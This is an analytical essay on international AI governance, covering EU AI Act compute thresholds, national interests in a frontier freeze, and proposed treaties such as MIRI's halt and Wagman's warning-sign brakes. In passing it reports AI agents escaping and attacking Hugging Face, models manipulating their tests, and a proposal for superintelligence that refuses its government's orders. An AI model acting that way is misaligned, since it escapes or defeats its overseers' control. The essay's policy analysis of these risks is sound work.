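The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train one, the law presumes that it matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". The number of operations is roughly six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) multiplied by the tokens in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while a model with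 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would exceed it, at about 1.08 × 10^25.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the obligations that come with crossing the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These obligations also apply to open-source developers. The list does not include a duty to stop training.

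A developer can also argue that its model is less capable than expected for the amount of computation used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model that is below the threshold but as capable as the leading models. It therefore uses the number of operations as a first estimate of capability and makes the final decision itself.

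The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company that keeps a model off that market avoids the Act's duties, however powerful the model is.

Two other provisions come closer to halting development. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which affects sales but not training. Companies can also comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This promise is a capability trigger covering development, but signing is voluntary and each developer judges the risks of its own models.

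In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, though the governor vetoed it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill went well beyond anything European negotiators considered for the AI Act. Legislators in the home state of several leading AI companies were thus willing to go further than the EU, a trailing power, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

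However, CSIS finds that Europe's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law. Being behind in AI may have made this easier, because most of the companies that pay for frontier testing are foreign. But the EU also regulates cars and chemicals heavily, and European companies are among the leaders in both, so its general tendency to regulate explains the breadth at least as well.

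### What Europe has delayed

In 2026 the EU also loosened parts of the AI Act. The largest change delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

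According to the amending law, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law extends concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones and softens a duty to train staff in AI. National governments called the package a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" in a press release carried in *Artificial Intelligence*, on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, accused the Commission of teaming up with the tech industry to deregulate.

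None of this delayed the duties for the largest models. The Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026, although models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. The same amending law gives the EU's AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models. European governments thus kept the rules for frontier developers, most of them foreign, and postponed rules that would have burdened many European businesses. This is a sensible way to protect domestic industry, but it doesn't show that they want to halt frontier development.

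### Europe's spending on its own AI

On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid to build seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract €20 billion from private investors. Each site would be about four times as powerful as the data centres in the EU's existing network of 19.

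Each gigafactory the EU plans to pay for could take a new model past the EU's own threshold of 10^25 operations in about 69 hours, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

The money is far from certain, though. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion had been committed and that the chips would still be American. By November, a dispute over the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget was holding up the plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. In a June report, the Commission had also predicted that European businesses and public authorities would continue to rely on American AI providers.

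The Commission wants its gigafactories to help train new models as well as run existing ones, so a European developer that hopes to use them would lose from an immediate ban. The best-known is Mistral, whose chief executive briefed EU leaders at their first AI summit, in Dublin on 13 November. The leaders also heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence. A government could still support a freeze while building gigafactories, since hospitals and factories need computing power to run existing models. It might also build them as insurance in case nobody agrees to a freeze.

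### "Pace the frontier"

In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said European AI was essential to the continent's future independence. In September 2026 she told the European Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this statement a major shift. In the same speech she called for Europe to "pace the frontier".

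This is the best European evidence for the prediction that preferences follow expected position, since a power that has stopped trying to win should be more willing to slow the race. But she spoke two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and cited warnings about self-improving models from the heads of the most advanced AI companies. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that she had copied her rhetoric almost wholesale from Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, is at the front of the race.

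Her proposal was also modest. She would invite the main developers to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), and would work with Canada, Britain and others on testing, verification and early warning. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a plan for systems that nobody could show to be under control. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that some members of the European Parliament doubted Europe could do much, as most leading developers are elsewhere.

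The leaders in Dublin were mainly concerned with competitiveness. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), von der Leyen estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological independence. European Council President António Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation but said leaders would return to the issue in February 2027. Postponing it for three months does not suggest that they see a freeze as an urgent European interest.

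### Middle powers that want frontier models of their own

Finland and Norway led the autumn's Call for Control, but earlier in 2026 each agreed with Canada to explore working together on frontier models. The Canadian and Norwegian ministers met on 19 February, during the India summit. In the Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, they named five areas for possible cooperation, including access to computing power and frontier models with safety "as a foundational design principle". They proposed no limit on development.

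The Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (April 2026) uses almost the same words. According to the Canadian Prime Minister's office, Mark Carney and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wanted to build capacity and reduce their dependence on others. Five months later, Stubb published the Call for Control.

An immediate freeze would hurt a country that hopes to build its own frontier model, but a duty to consult when a system crosses a threshold wouldn't hinder it. A cap well above today's best models might even help it catch up. That ambition may explain why Finland and Norway asked for consultation rather than a ban.

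Canada has been the busiest organiser of these partnerships. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) announced a group for trusted partners, which Norway and Finland then considered joining. Canada had also agreed with the EU to explore joint research that builds on the EU's Frontier AI initiative, according to the *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (Government of Canada, 2025). In all these texts, governments mostly promise to explore possibilities. Ministers can promise that without much money or any real expectation of reaching the frontier, so the texts are better evidence of what governments hope to do than of what they plan to do.

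### Trusted partners and access to American models

On 12 June Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's two best models, barring access for foreign nationals, including those of allied countries. Three days later the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

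Under a capability trigger run by the US, allies could lose access to a dangerous model while American agencies and companies continued to use it. Even an ally with no hope of catching up therefore has reason to want a say in the trigger, or at least guaranteed access. The US could offer either in return for political support.

Dependence could make allies cautious about supporting limits that the US opposes. At the Evian summit, von der Leyen argued that both sides gained if Europe used the best models, and she praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. But losing access without warning could push governments to build their own systems or seek international rules.

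In the following months, five of the six G7 members other than the US signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. Italy was not among the first signatories of either. Reliance on American models evidently didn't stop the five from supporting tests and incident reports that Washington had not endorsed. That reliance might still explain why none of them proposed a ban, which would interrupt the supply of better models and anger the US far more, but the countries' own AI industries would explain it equally well.

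### What developing countries ask for together

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 were originally about safety. In February 2026, India became the first developing country to host one, which was called the AI Impact Summit. CSIS finds that the focus of such meetings had shifted by then from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption. This shift began at the Paris summit in 2025, so developing countries were not solely responsible for it.

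More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Its seven themes, together with the main headings of the African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy and the mandate of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, give a rough idea of what developing countries ask for. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue, a forum, in 2025 and scheduled its first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

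| Text | Headings on benefits, access, investment or skills | Headings on safety or oversight | Headings on limiting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy, 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| Global Dialogue mandate, 2025 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 |

The remaining headings include human rights, science and cooperation between governments. Counting headings is a crude measure, because one heading on safety could contain a strong demand. Rich countries also helped shape the UN mandate and the declaration. The mandate excludes military AI. Of the three, only the African strategy comes from developing countries alone, and even that gives more space to capturing the benefits than to avoiding the risks. African governments followed it in 2025 by proposing a $60 billion fund for computing power, skills and companies.

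The G77, a UN group of more than 130 developing countries that works closely with China, has often objected to restrictions on technology. At its Havana summit in 2023, it rejected technological monopolies and warned dominant countries against using their lead to hold others back. In 2024, many of its members co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. A government that sees chip controls as an attempt to contain it may see a freeze the same way, because a freeze would keep today's leaders ahead.

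### States that hope to build

Among developing countries without a frontier model, India would lose the most from an immediate freeze. In 2024 its government approved a five-year programme of about $1.25 billion that subsidises computing power and helps Indian companies train their own models. In its official guidelines of November 2025, the government saw no need for a new AI law. During the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

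The United Arab Emirates has trained its own Falcon models and plans one of the world's largest data-centre campuses in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, in 2025. Both countries depend on American chips, which require US export licences. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so a ban would hurt the Emirates as an investor as well as a builder.

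A state that hopes to build advanced AI needs time, chips and engineers. We would therefore expect it to reject an immediate ban and oppose export controls, though it could accept a capability trigger set well above its own level if it had some say in the tests. India fits this pattern, since it has sought chips and partners and has not called for a ban. The Emirates' signature on the Call for Control also fits, because the Call would trigger only a meeting.

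Brazil also wants to build AI, but it is more willing to regulate it. In 2024 its government announced a plan to spend 23 billion reais on AI by 2028, partly on a supercomputer and models trained on Portuguese. That December its Senate passed a bill that bans some uses of AI and puts duties on risky ones, as the EU's law does. Brazil also joined China's new AI organisation in Shanghai, so it isn't relying on the US alone for partners.

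### States that hope to buy

Kenya and South Africa have AI researchers and startups but little chance of training a frontier model soon. Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 focuses on infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. South Africa used its G20 presidency in 2025 to promote an AI initiative for Africa, and the African company Cassava Technologies chose South Africa for its first data centre with advanced Nvidia chips.

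The size of the gap between American and Chinese models hardly matters to buyers. A narrow gap may even help them, because two suppliers with similar products have to compete on price. A ban on more capable models would deprive buyers of future improvements, and a trigger that stopped the release of open weights could remove their cheapest option. These interests should lead buyers to support independent tests and incident reports, as long as the rules guarantee access.

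Kenya and South Africa both signed the Call for Control, which combines those requests with a promise not to widen the gap in access. These terms are close to what a buyer should want. The two countries also gave up very little by signing, because neither has a frontier developer.

### States that mainly fear harm

Countries with unreliable electricity and few AI businesses may expect more harm than benefit from frontier AI. Criminals and armed groups can use the technology against people there, and automation abroad can take away work that poor countries do for rich ones. Nigeria's defence minister made a version of this argument when he warned that autonomous weapons would spread far beyond the advanced states. Nigeria also has an active technology industry, so it may want to buy AI for other uses even if it fears these weapons.

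None of the joint texts from developing countries calls for a ban on frontier AI, although governments that expect mostly harm from the technology should favour one, because they have little to give up. Such governments usually negotiate through large groups like the G77, where other members, including India, Brazil and the Gulf states, would object to a freeze. Governments that expect mostly harm also face fraud, fake images and other harms from existing models, which a ban on superintelligence would not remove.

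| What the state mainly hopes for or fears | Examples | What its interest predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced models | India, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, partly Brazil | No immediate ban; perhaps a distant trigger with shared tests |
| Buying good, cheap models | Kenya, South Africa | Tests and incident reports with guaranteed access |
| Avoiding harm from others' AI | Countries with little AI industry and weak defences against misuse | A ban, or a trigger with an international halt |

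Fear of the US cannot fully explain developing countries' silence about a ban. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI, with only the US and Paraguay against. Many developing countries were evidently willing to outvote the leading state on AI when they had little to lose. In 2017 they also helped adopt a ban on nuclear weapons over the objections of every nuclear-armed NATO country. They may treat AI differently because most of them have no use for nuclear weapons but want AI for their clinics, schools and farms.

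## Proposed deals meant to satisfy both leaders and laggards

Governments have so far asked one another for little more than tests, incident reports and consultations. Researchers outside government have drafted much stronger deals, each based on guesses about what the US, China or other states would want before signing. Most of them write from the US or Britain, so their guesses about Washington are probably better than those about Beijing.

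### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a ban like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence could work. The US and China would together stop large-scale AI training, then bring in all other countries.

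The draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and would have to let inspectors monitor the training. Below 10^22, it could train without restriction. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10^23 operations on further training of an existing model.

These limits are far below today's frontier. The ban begins at a tenth of the threshold for the EU's extra duties. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^23 operations, just under the limit. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted compute.

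Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster just within the limit would take 18 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and five years to reach the ban at 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore do some training without reporting it as required, but it would need years to get near the ban.

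The draft also bans some research, though Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would fall below the ban's threshold in about two years. The research ban would probably hurt China more than the US, since a country with few chips depends more on using them efficiently.

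Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI. The gap would stay at 30 on the 100-point scale used earlier, and American companies would keep the better models and most of the chips that run them. Yet Scher and colleagues list giving up the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They presumably mean the lead the US might have built, and the freedom to act on it without asking China.

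They also considered and rejected waiting to pause until later, as a capability trigger would allow. Developers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so they may find out only after training it. Governments would then have to control how people used that model as well as how companies trained new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. Meanwhile, chips would spread and states might build secret data centres.

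The July attack on Hugging Face supports the point about prediction, because OpenAI found out what its agents would do only after they had escaped. But it also exposes a weakness in the draft, which mainly restricts training, because those agents ran on existing models. A freeze signed now would leave much more capable AI in use than one signed when MIRI published the draft in November 2025.

### A veto for each side

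An Executive Council would run the agreement by unanimous decision. The US and China would be its only members at first, and perhaps permanently. A technical body would track chips, carry out inspections and update the thresholds, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a threshold for up to 30 days without the Council's approval.

Under MIRI's proposal, every monitored training run would also need the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a model with less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. American officials would have the same power in China. The Trump administration seems unlikely to accept this. However, the arrangement would give the US a right to inspect Chinese data centres, which a domestic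 trigger can't provide.

Both countries would also have to agree to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and think the halt might last for decades. A trailing state would gain from the veto because the leader could not resume alone. But the leader could also keep the trailing state in second place for decades by refusing to lift the limits.

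A state that wanted to leave the deal would have to give 12 months' notice and help disable its large clusters of AI chips. The other members could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence. The US has most of the world's AI chips, so it would have the most to disable.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, but argue that fear could change this quickly. In the meantime, they propose a staged route. The two countries would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and by counting their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel that the White House announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Such steps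 require little of a government, though, and it could take them all without intending to accept the halt.

### Countries outside the agreement

A leader that stops developing AI has to worry that competitors who continue will catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

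MIRI answers this worry mainly with the chip supply chain, which depends on a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and three Korean and American makers of fast memory. If their home countries joined, outsiders could not buy or make enough chips for frontier training, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also check that nobody was renting their data centres to train a forbidden model from abroad.

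Because researchers could still move, the draft would forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and those who did could face arrest. It would also pay for former AI developers to take up safer research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for intelligence services to watch.

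Under MIRI's proposal, hesitant countries that joined the coalition would get technical help and access to its computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would have part of their costs covered. These benefits resemble the civilian assistance in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips and might have their AI services barred from members' markets. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

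The argument about chips is convincing for a country such as Brazil, which could hardly build a rival supply chain in secret. It is weaker for countries that already own many advanced chips, and MIRI accepts that they must join. Seizing hardware would also be unrealistic against Russia, which has nuclear weapons. MIRI cites Iran and North Korea as examples of how the world handles rule-breakers, but North Korea built the bomb despite sanctions. The world has survived that failure, but MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, so its proposed agreement would have to work better than the nuclear one.

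Most trailing states would also have no vote on the Council. Europe and the Global South would be accepting a limit that the two strongest AI powers could together tighten, loosen or abolish. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it treats states unequally, and might object to this arrangement too, even though the training limits would apply equally to everyone.

### A coalition of middle powers

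Another proposal is for middle powers to join forces to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, without counting on help from the United States or China at first. The premise is that a country that cannot win the race can otherwise only ally itself with a superpower and hope to keep its sovereignty once that superpower dominates the world. Such an ally would also have little influence over whether the superpower loses control of its AI. On this view, most middle powers would be better off if nobody built superintelligence.

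Coalition members would first put themselves under a system of chip tracking and training limits like MIRI's. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research, with a penalty for each. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would grow from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that such research is as threatening as an armed attack.

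This is a capability trigger that the trailing states control. The US and China wouldn't have to consent to it, though they would suffer the penalties. At first it would do little to change the gap between the two superpowers, and it might set back the member states, which would have stopped while the superpowers continued. If it worked, each superpower would eventually have to join or risk isolation, and the race would end for both.

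The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This would protect the first signatories, who would not be bound until enough others had joined. The population condition would be harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea produce more than a quarter of world output at market exchange rates but have only about 9% of the world's population. They would need India to join, or several countries the size of Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. Most large developing countries have been asking for more access to AI, so a coalition that began by cutting trade in AI would need to offer them a lot to join.

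Even a coalition of that size could break up if the US or China pressed its members one at a time. As an invented example, suppose success is worth 100 to each member and one ordinary member's departure lowers the chance of success by two percentage points. That member loses 2 by leaving, so an American offer worth 3 is enough to persuade it to leave. If the Netherlands left and took ASML with it, the chance might fall by 30 points, and the offer would have to be worth more than 30. But the US would also press the Netherlands hardest, and it has already persuaded the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China.

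Defenders of the plan accept that this problem is real and that the first version did not address it. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the example, a penalty of 5 would raise the offer needed to lure away an ordinary member from 2 to 7. But the remaining members would have to impose the penalties, and each of them may be getting offers too. The defenders also reply that governments would refuse such offers if they believed that even the best outcome of the race would end their own independence. That would probably be enough, but it makes the plan depend on a belief that few governments have expressed.

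The coalition also needs to act early, even though few voters see the danger then, because its sanctions would lose their force later. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two or three years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at permanent dominance.

### Helping the United States in return for guarantees

Forethought starts from much the same fear but gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. Its essay describes a future in which the US produces 99% of the world's output, and suggests that allies avoid irrelevance by helping the US compete with China. In return, it suggests they insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

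The plan sets no limit on AI at first. The gap in building models could grow indefinitely, and the essay advises middle powers against trying to build frontier models. They would aim instead to stay rich and secure through access to them. The essay argues that AI is worth little without factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the US. If several AI companies competed on price, much of the profit would go to the owners of those assets.

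To get these terms, an ally needs an alternative to the US, and China is the only one Forethought sees. Its essay argues that middle powers should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the US if Washington refuses them access, though it acknowledges that this is far outside what politicians will discuss today. An ally might start to consider it after the export controls of June 2026, which temporarily cut allies off from Anthropic's best models. But threatening to supply China would alarm Washington and could speed up the race.

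Forethought also considers how to hold the US to its promise once it no longer needs its allies. One idea is to give allies kill switches that would destroy American data centres if the US withdrew access. Another is to design superintelligence so that it refuses to help the US attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. On an optimistic view, the US would give up little by agreeing to this, since it could still grow as rich as it liked and had no plans to conquer its allies.

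The essay also gives reasons to doubt such a promise. It would be binding only if the US couldn't retrain the AI, replace it with another, change the law or send soldiers to the data centre. The government would have to permanently hand military and political power to the AI. Inspectors couldn't confirm that the promise was binding by examining the training run, because they would have to judge whether the AI could withstand an attempt by people and other AI systems to overthrow it. The essay expects a gradual transfer of control at best, and advises allies to start with smaller demands, such as seeing the instructions given to AI systems in the US government.

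A middle power's choice between this plan and the anti-superintelligence coalition should depend mostly on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. Guaranteed access is a good hedge against American domination, but it gives no protection against an AI that nobody controls. A government that puts that risk at 1% might reasonably choose access, but favourable terms would be of little use to one that puts it at 30%.

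### Threatening China's trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) focus on China as the closest competitor to the US. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the US should be ready to threaten to throttle trade, so that China prefers a deal that slows both countries to no deal.

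Reasonable evidence supports their view of China. Hajdari notes that, in a Stanford comparison, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026, and that countries making such progress seldom agree to slow down. In September, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who saw no real difference between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused. The experts said both camps wanted to contain China and keep the American lead. The newspaper has an incentive to portray American motives this way, but Chinese officials may well believe it.

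Roussel and colleagues' model illustrates how a threat might work. In the earlier example, the laggard got 0.12 if both states paused and 0.21 if it raced while the leader paused, so a penalty above 0.09 would make it keep to the pause. That penalty is small compared with the 0.88 that the leader expects from a mutual pause, so the leader could accept some loss to impose it. The example assumes that the laggard believes the threat and cannot retaliate.

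China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, the White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on exporting them. Six months later, Chu (2026), in *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit*, reported that Beijing had instead added to its means of economic pressure. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, attributes the failure of earlier trade pressure to rare earths and rerouted supply chains.

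A narrower threat aimed at chips might be harder to escape. In November 2026 Tencent said that its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business. An analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) attributed such delays to American export controls. The US already imposes those controls and could threaten to tighten them, but offering to relax them in exchange for China accepting limits may give it more leverage. A threat also works only if the other side believes the pressure will stop once it complies, and Chinese leaders who see every American proposal as containment may doubt that.

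Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes Washington as torn between trading its technology controls for concessions and enforcing them strictly, and calls a mixture of the two the most likely result. A US threat to cut off China's chip supply over AI safety is less credible if the US might sell China chips next month as part of a trade deal.

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, published a few weeks before Goldstein and Salib's essay, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) argued that the two subjects should stay apart. She wanted each government to learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it, and warned that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Goldstein and Salib would presumably answer that polite talks give China no reason to accept second place. Thorbecke's approach looks better for modest steps such as sharing information,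 since a trade war could end the talks, but it is less clear that her approach could ever produce a slowdown.

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, questions whether the US needs China's agreement before it slows down. He thinks people who expect China to win if the US slows down misjudge China's capabilities, and his title likens their fear to American alarm over Soviet missiles in the 1950s. The US advantage in chips supports his view. MIRI's estimate that China would catch up within about six months of an American pause is evidence against it, although catching up with a rival that has stopped is easier than beating one that has only slowed down. If Vagle is right, a leader can safely slow down a little on its own and doesn't need to risk a trade war to do so.

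Goldstein and Salib also suggested an inducement in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (April 2025), proposing that the two countries together back the world's best AI laboratory. Neither country would then be second, which would address China's objection more directly than any threat. The US would have to share the lead outright, which Trump has rejected.

### Shared warning signs and enforceable brakes

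In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, proposes that the two countries negotiate only about when to slow or stop AI development, without otherwise limiting its speed. She argues that they disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI but share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, since neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, build its own successors or help someone make a biological weapon.

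Her plan is a capability trigger that acts early. The two countries would agree on warning signs and on which kinds of development must slow or pause when the signs appear, before any system has the dangerous ability itself. Her examples include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human direction
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities
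- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- methods of development that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing

This partly answers MIRI's objection to waiting, since restrictions would take effect before AI reached the dangerous level. But someone would still have to know how far a warning sign is from the danger. If AI's share of research work rose from 40% to 60% in a year, one government might see an emergency while the other saw a welcome rise in productivity.

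As with any trigger, the plan's effect on the gap between leader and laggard depends on which sign sets it off. A sign linked to computing power would probably stop American companies first. One linked to automated research might too, if their models are better at it. China might therefore prefer the plan to a freeze, and the US would have reason to argue over every sign on the list.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be likely enough to come to light, and costly enough when it does, that both sides choose to comply. In the simplest case, a state gains G by cheating, the others detect it with probability p, and it then loses L. Cheating doesn't pay if

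p × L > G.

With G = 10 and a 50% chance of detection, the loss L has to exceed 20 to deter cheating. If inspectors catch only one cheat in five, it has to exceed 50. With superintelligence, a state that cheats successfully may become too powerful to punish, and L is then close to zero. Detection therefore has to come early, which is another reason to put the brake well before the danger.

Wagman once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. Its record shows that enforcement without trust can work but has limits. When the Task Force puts a country on its public list of those with weak controls, banks elsewhere become wary of that country, and many governments have changed their laws to get off the list. The US and China are both members, and the Task Force has never listed either, so its methods are largely untested on the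 two states that matter most here.

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by someone with arms control experience at the State Department, casts doubt on whether China would keep such a bargain. It rates the Chinese government's willingness to make and honour strong commitments on AI safety as low. Wagman would reply that her plan relies only on detecting violations and attaching consequences to them, not on willingness. That is a fair answer once a treaty is in force, but China would first have to agree to the inspections.

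A trailing state might also accept limits because it can itself stop a leader that breaks them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. If China were confident that it could sabotage a US project, it would have less to fear from being behind under an agreement, since the US could not safely break the agreement and use its lead to seek dominance. China would also know that any secret project of its own might be sabotaged.

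### Which plans take control away from the leader

| Plan | Rule | Whom it binds first | Effect on the gap | Inducement or threat | Does the leader give up control of the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | No training above 10^24 operations; limits on research | US and China together | Holds it roughly where it is | Mutual inspection; shared computing for other members, sanctions for outsiders | Yes, China gets a veto |
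| Middle-power coalition | Members halt and punish dangerous research elsewhere | Its own members | Little at first; stops the race if superpowers join | Trade restrictions, rising to isolation | Yes, without its consent: members decide when penalties begin |
| Forethought | Guaranteed access, with a pause as a fallback | US, by a promise to its allies | Lets it grow in building AI, narrows it in using AI | Help against China; threat to supply China instead | Not at first; later yes, through kill switches or an AI that refuses orders |
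| Goldstein and Salib | Pacing by both countries | US and China together | Must not leave China permanently second | Threat to throttle trade | Probably, since China would not let the US judge compliance alone |
| Wagman | Slow or pause when agreed warning signs appear | Whoever shows the signs first, probably the US | Could narrow it, depending on the signs | Detection and a high cost for cheating | Yes, over the definition; she leaves open who reads the signs |

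Only the first stage of Forethought's plan lets the US decide alone when its own companies stop, and that stage doesn't limit AI development at all. Every plan that would restrain both the US and China requires the leader to share the decision with its closest rival or lose it to a coalition. Although the drafters differ in many other ways, none of them expects China to accept a trigger run from Washington, which is the only kind the US government has used so far.

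The plans offer other trailing states much less than they offer China. MIRI's Council has two members, Wagman's bargain is between Washington and Beijing, and Goldstein and Salib focus on what China will accept. A country such as Kenya would gain safety if these deals worked, and perhaps some computing time, but it would have no say over the limits. The middle-power coalition would give it a say, but joining would cut it off from the American and Chinese AI services it now hopes to buy.
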